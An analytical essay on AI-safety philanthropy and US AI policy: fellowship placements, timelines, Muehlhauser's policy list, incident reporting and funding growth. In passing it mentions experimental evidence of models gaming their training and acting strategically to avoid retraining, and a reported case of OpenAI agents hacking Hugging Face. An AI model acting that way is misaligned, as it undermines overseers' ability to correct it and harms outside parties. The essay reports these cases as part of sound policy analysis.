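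Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to place its people where they might write the rules for AI, as the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later recounted. Some critics also feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now.

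Horizon replied that it does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and that Horizon turns down donors who want to influence specific policies. He also said that he had run the project independently of Open Philanthropy from the start, and that people who have worked at AI companies are sometimes those companies' sharpest critics.

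Stretton treats Open Philanthropy as though it were the AI industry, but it was a philanthropic funder and did not sell AI. It had given OpenAI a large grant, and Lazzaro reports that it was tied to both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is a good reason for disclosure. The complaint about priorities is also weaker than it first appears, because the fellows worked on varied subjects. Some checked AI tools for unfairness, the kind of present harm that critics accused the program of neglecting. A licensing plan would restrain AI companies, although large firms might get licenses more easily than small ones.

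But Horizon's answer is incomplete, because a funder can influence Congress without giving anyone instructions, by paying for experts on some subjects and not others. An overworked Senate office offered a free AI specialist will probably do more about AI. Zwetsloot himself thought that government needs this expertise permanently in-house, and that fellowships are too small to be a long-term solution.

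The defense also makes it harder for the funder to know what its money will achieve. Fellows with no shared agenda may take opposite sides on a question such as licensing, and nobody can say in advance whether their combined influence will reduce the risk of catastrophe. The case for the program then depends on the belief that better-informed governments make better decisions about AI. That is plausible, but better-informed government is one of the goals on which Muehlhauser had found no agreement.

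### Whether there is still time for a slow career

Muehlhauser's range for the start of a crunch time begins in 2025. If one began that year and lasted 2 to 15 years, it would end between 2027 and 2040. Forecasts made in November 2026 are spread across much the same period.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large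 an effect by November. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But most of the forecasters' simpler projections also give 2027, and the slowest gives mid-2028.

Patel reports that Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Comparing that with 2027 exaggerates the disagreement, because AI could take over AI research long before it can do every other job. Forecasts of the same event are a fairer comparison. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the November update, gives more than 50%.

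The difference matters for anyone choosing a career now. Suppose a person could do useful work immediately, or train for two years and then be twice as useful. Suppose also that the training would be worthless if the explosion came first. If the immediate work is worth 1, training is worth 1.6 (0.8 × 2) on Erdil's odds and less than 1 (0.5 × 2) on Kokotajlo's, so Erdil should recommend the training and Kokotajlo should not. The example understates the value of training, since governments will still need competent people after an explosion if humans are still in charge. It also understates the value of working now, because that work may affect the decisions that matter most if the explosion is close.

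On Horizon's ordinary timetable, someone who applied by the August 2026 deadline would begin training in January 2027, start work around that summer and finish a first year in the summer of 2028. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI could replace researchers at the leading companies while this person is still new to the job. If full automation arrived at Erdil's median date, the same person would have more than a decade of experience by then.

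Horizon now also offers quicker routes for people who have already built careers elsewhere. The call reposted by Binghamton University includes a new senior level, for people typically with at least 12 years of work experience, and mentions an AI Rapid Response Fellowship that places experienced professionals in executive branch offices as soon as possible.

The advice has therefore aged differently for different people. A member of the 2022 class who stayed in government now has more than four years of experience, close to the start of the period Muehlhauser had in mind. An experienced engineer or lawyer should probably look now for a job close to the people making decisions. Students have a harder choice, because Horizon's junior fellows can work only at think tanks and few offices would give a new graduate much responsibility. But even Kokotajlo's forecast leaves a real chance that the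 explosion will not come before 2029, and students have little influence now, so they give up less by spending the time on training. What they learn matters more than it did in 2021. If AI soon writes better policy memos than people do, skill at writing them will lose much of its value, but the trust of the officials who read them may stay valuable for longer.

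## When to commit to particular policies

In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (April 2023), Muehlhauser quoted his sentence from 2020 about how difficult it was to know which intermediate goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. He then wrote that much had changed, and listed 12 US policy goals that he tentatively thought would improve those odds.

Muehlhauser does not explain in detail what had changed. ChatGPT had come out less than five months earlier, and he says many people were asking him for policy ideas after recent advances in AI. He thinks the United States generally regulates too much, but he makes an exception when half the experts on a technology see a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

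### The 12 ideas

Most of the list concerns "frontier" models, meaning highly general ones above some threshold of capability or training cost.

| Area | Muehlhauser's proposals | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing clusters | Security features on cutting-edge chips; tracking of those chips, with a license for anyone who assembles large numbers of them | Show the government who could train a dangerous model |
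| Frontier models | Export controls; a license to develop them; strict information security; safety testing, partly by an independent auditor | Limit the spread of dangerous models and detect their dangers |
| Research | Public money for selected work on alignment, on how models work internally and on testing them; public money for defensive information security | Help safety methods catch up with capabilities |
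| Accidents and incentives | Incident reporting; clearer liability for harm; an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety; ways to shut down large clusters quickly | Help regulators learn, reward caution and allow an emergency stop |

A funder cannot judge each policy alone, because the policies depend on one another. Muehlhauser argues that the security requirements would be hard to implement without licenses for models, and that developers could evade other rules by using undeclared chips. Licensing without chip tracking might therefore burden only the companies that obey the law.

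Licenses and compulsory tests are the kind of tighter regulation that Muehlhauser feared in 2020 might push development towards less careful states. Export controls and better security, also on the list, would make this less likely by making American models harder for those states to obtain. He also thought the existing controls on chipmaking equipment might be a necessary complement, since they help preserve a single supply chain that future rules could cover. He expected the United States to act first and then persuade other influential countries to follow, as it had with its October 2022 chip controls.

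Muehlhauser left out policies whose only benefit would be to slow AI, such as a law barring developers from relying on "fair use" to train models on copyrighted text. He gave priority to policies that would slow AI and also reduce a specific danger. He thought being able to slow AI during the most dangerous period was more important than slowing it in 2023.

Muehlhauser cautioned that the views were his own, not Open Philanthropy's, that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, and that any of them could do more harm than good. No one had worked them out in enough detail to implement them immediately. He also disclosed that he sat on the board of Anthropic, one of the companies the rules would cover, though he owned no shares in it and received no pay. That removes the most obvious financial motive, but a board member may still tend to favor rules that his company can accept.

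### The case of chip subsidies

A footnote describes how Muehlhauser changed his mind about two policies. In spring 2022 he weakly favored subsidies for American chip factories and public funding for AI research. A year later he weakly expected both to do harm, partly because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner, though he added that more analysis could change his mind again. He thought admitting more skilled immigrants might be an exception, because it moves talent between countries without creating more of it, but he was unsure, since the same people might advance AI faster in the United States.

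In the summer of 2022, Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which included large subsidies for chip factories. A funder that had campaigned for the subsidies because of Muehlhauser's earlier view would have succeeded within months, but would have regretted it within a year, when the subsidies would have been difficult to undo.

A funder who only weakly favors a policy should expect little net benefit from it, and so loses little by waiting. The case for committing is stronger when the policy would be easy to reverse or its worst plausible result is mild. Incident reporting is therefore a better early choice than a licensing system, which could entrench a few companies, or a subsidy for building factories.

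### Tyler Cowen's objections

The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the list on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in a post titled *Ideas for regulating AI safety*, and objected to much of it. He accepted some of the ideas, provided regulators apply them liberally, and noted that new iPhones need regulatory approval without much harm to progress. He could not tell how strict the licenses and tests would be or who would decide.

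Cowen's strongest objection is to the security features on chips. He thought they seemed to lead to a "complete surveillance society", at least for computers. He expected such a rule to drive activity underground, and asked whether he could still bring in a computer from Mexico. Muehlhauser's proposal covers only cutting-edge chips, so an ordinary laptop would be exempt. But a fixed threshold would eventually cover ordinary chips as they improve, unless regulators kept raising it. A government that can shut down chips remotely in an emergency could also use that power for other purposes.

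He also opposes making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable for what people do with it. Muehlhauser had in mind concrete harms, including those caused by a developer's negligent security, and thought a new framework should deal with models that carry out actions. The objection is weaker in those cases because there may be no user who intended the harm.

Finally, Cowen asked why Muehlhauser wanted so many regulations but did not propose ending the government subsidies that speed up AI. The footnote on chip factories is a partial answer, since it shows that Muehlhauser had turned against new subsidies. But he did not say what should happen to existing ones, and Cowen is right that someone who fears faster progress should have a view on that. Cowen also complained that nobody had modeled the fears behind the list. Muehlhauser was candid that his post should not convince anyone,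 but that leaves a critic very little reasoning to examine.

### Incident reporting becomes law in California

Muehlhauser wanted AI developers to report certain accidents and close calls, as airlines do, so that regulators could see where the dangers were and adapt. Many of the reports could stay confidential. California adopted a version of this idea in SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026.

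SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It exempts the reports from public-records requests. These rules are close to what Muehlhauser had proposed, but they are state law and cover fewer close calls, because much of the definition of an incident requires that someone has died or been hurt. In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen named SB 53 as an example of the safety requirements they considered valuable.

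After an incident is reported, somebody has to investigate it. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for software developers. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that OpenAI brought in two main outside groups to analyze the breach. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving helped to start and still funds. In aviation a public body investigates accidents, but here OpenAI chose the investigators, and a philanthropic funder had paid for much of their expertise.

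### Whether the money followed the list

Muehlhauser's list was a bigger change in his stated opinions than in his grants. In November 2024, he wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) that most of Open Philanthropy's funding in this area had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, rather than to advocacy for specific interventions. The reason was much the same as in 2020: he was still very unsure how large the risks were and what would reduce them. His team spent almost no time advocating policies itself, but it funded many people and organizations to develop and promote their own ideas, some of which were nearly opposite.

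The main criticism of this approach came from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025 after the large AI safety funders turned it down. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, by a member of its staff, argues that advocacy projects compete for a far smaller pool of money than research projects do. The group's executive director estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate working on American AI policy, and thought the ratio should be reversed. In his view, there were already plenty of good ideas, but hardly anyone was turning them into bills or persuading legislators to pass them. He suspected that grantmakers favored research because most of them had been researchers.

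Muehlhauser's caveat partly supports this. If nobody had worked out the 12 ideas well enough to implement them, the next useful step was to draft them, which more general research would not do. But drafting a bill also exposes its weaknesses, so a funder can pay for the drafting before deciding whether to support a campaign.

The director's other complaint was that funders judged applications by intuition. He had run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which applicants earned points for measurable results, such as the share of clients who got health insurance. Open Philanthropy sent his group a short explanation without scores, saying that the group's impact did not meet an especially high standard for lobbying organizations, for which donations are scarce.

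The funder published its criteria, and Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* still lists them: the project's theory of change, the applicant's track record and judgment, the risks, the cost-effectiveness and the scale. The funder applies them "holistically", without published weights. The complaint is therefore right about scoring, but wrong if it means that there were no criteria.

Points would not have solved the funder's main problem. The director suggested measures such as meetings with congressional officials, mentions in the press and edits to legislation. These measure whether a campaign is effective, not whether its policy is good, so a successful campaign for chip subsidies in 2022 would have scored very well whether or not the subsidies were good policy. Written estimates of how likely each grant was to help or harm would be more useful, because the funder could later compare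 them with events and with one another. One fund manager had suggested to the director that funders count "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right.

Muehlhauser wrote his 2024 posts before this criticism. He warned that most guesses about why Open Philanthropy had rejected a project were wrong. Sometimes a project was good but suited another donor better, and his team advised more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures. For example, Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy. Muehlhauser thought other donors had millions of dollars available for such work but too few promising projects to fund. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed because he thought Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy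 influenced, and that its preferences discouraged people from starting such projects. Muehlhauser said the figure was wrong, particularly for his own team.

In December 2024 Muehlhauser wrote that the greatest barrier to reducing the risk was a lack of political will, and he encouraged people with strong fears to argue for them loudly. But he credited most concrete progress to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly out of public view. His examples included government AI safety institutes, companies' safety policies, the draft European code of practice and American controls on chip exports. Habryka's best guess, held without much confidence, was that these achievements had done more harm than good. He thought the chip controls were driving an arms race with China and the companies' policies had delayed real regulation. If well-informed people can disagree about whether policies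 helped even after governments and companies have adopted them, scoring applications is unlikely to settle the question beforehand.

The funder has since hired more people with political experience. Melanie Harris, its senior policy adviser, joined in April 2025 after more than seven years in the federal government, including time on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee (Coefficient Giving, *Melanie Harris*). Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, took charge of its work on American AI policy in July 2026 (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). These hires address part of the criticism, though they may not have been a response to it.

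### What changed by 2025

Berger and Oehlsen described how the funder's situation had changed since the 2020 post. AI had advanced quickly, and annual spending on AI data centers had passed $200 billion. The heads of the leading companies agreed that catastrophe was a real risk. There was also experimental evidence of models exploiting flaws in their training or behaving strategically to avoid retraining. Governments, especially the United States and China, had begun to compete over AI, and the industry was using its growing wealth to fund organized opposition to safety efforts.

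The funder now had three aims. "Visibility" means knowing what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, through work such as tests for dangerous abilities, forecasting and journalism. "Safeguards" are technical and political measures to prevent the worst outcomes, such as methods of controlling models and laws that require developers to take precautions. "Capacity" means having enough skilled people and effective organizations to respond.

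The work on capacity is largely the field-building of 2020, and much of the work on visibility continues the earlier research. The funder has also kept its commitment to fund people who disagree. Berger and Oehlsen mention two studies, both by groups it had supported, with conflicting results on whether language models help people make biological weapons. The larger change is in safeguards, where Berger and Oehlsen say that governments have many policy tools they can and should use now, which goes well beyond anything in the 2020 post. Berger and Oehlsen remain skeptical of rules that would do little about the worst risks.

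Berger and Oehlsen also consider it very important for democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries. That is in tension with Muehlhauser's doubts about boosting the American industry. Both views can be right if democracies keep their lead by denying chips to rivals rather than by speeding up their own development, but Habryka blames chip restrictions for the arms race.

### Faster and larger grants in 2026

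Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals sought work that would make policies concrete. Applicants could develop a proposal in enough detail for officials to debate and implement it, or argue that an existing proposal was unwise. They also had to show that they had thought about how their project might do harm. Coefficient Giving had hoped to keep the call open indefinitely but closed it on 25 January 2026 so that staff could spend more time looking for important gaps and filling them. It expected its spending on AI governance to keep growing.

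This is a more active role than Muehlhauser's in 2020, and it gives the funder more responsibility for being right. When a funder decides which organizations ought to exist, it has to judge for itself what matters, instead of relying partly on applicants' judgment as it can when choosing among applications.

Grants have also become much larger. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organization committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and will likely commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Most grants now need approval from only one person besides the main investigator. A $10 million grant for an institute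 that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation.

The funder says it is hurrying because powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and because organizations need time to hire and plan, which makes money worth more to them now than in two years. In 2020 Muehlhauser could treat saving the money as a reasonable alternative to making a doubtful grant. Saving is now less attractive, but deciding quickly leaves less time to notice how a grant might do harm. That risk is smaller for a grant to a mathematics institute than it would be for a grant to a campaign to change the law.

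In September 2026 the funder invited people to found new organizations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have accident investigators, trial regulators and independent auditors. It calls talent the bottleneck, as Muehlhauser did in 2021. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, founders can start with $200,000 to $2 million to test an idea over 9 to 18 months, and successful organizations may later receive $200 million or more. Small first grants let the funder learn before it commits more. They help less when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe because, as the funder warns applicants, success is nearly impossible to measure.

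The funder may also lack the staff to make all these decisions well. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, by a former member of the funder's AI governance team, says the field is already missing good opportunities because it has too few grantmakers.

### Money from AI companies

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could bring far more money into the field. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. But they can withdraw the pledge, and its value depends on the share price (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard 2026).

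Berger told Smith that, by one estimate, new giving could reach roughly $40 billion a year if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Only part of this would go to AI safety, and Berger said he had basically no idea how much would pass through Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving already depends less on Good Ventures than it did. Berger (2026) writes in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, over twice as much as the year before.

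The new money would make it easier to fund policy work but harder to keep that work independent. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' value. Strict liability or licensing could lower the price of the shares that donors plan to give away. A group that hopes for the money may therefore avoid such policies, even if no donor interferes with its grant.

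Berger says that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that groups he had helped to fund regularly backed policies that nearly all the leading AI companies opposed. He later posted about 30 examples of staff and grantees criticizing those companies, but withdrew two after a reader's question revealed that the journalists were not grantees. The examples show that people with the funder's support could speak freely, but they predate the listing.

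Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna has paid for most of the funder's grants, has dealt with part of the problem. In 2025 he moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. He no longer stands to profit personally from those shares, but while the charity holds them, it has more to give when Anthropic does well. Muehlhauser had hoped for several large funders with different strengths and strategies. The listings may produce such funders, but many of the new donors would owe their wealth to the same few companies.
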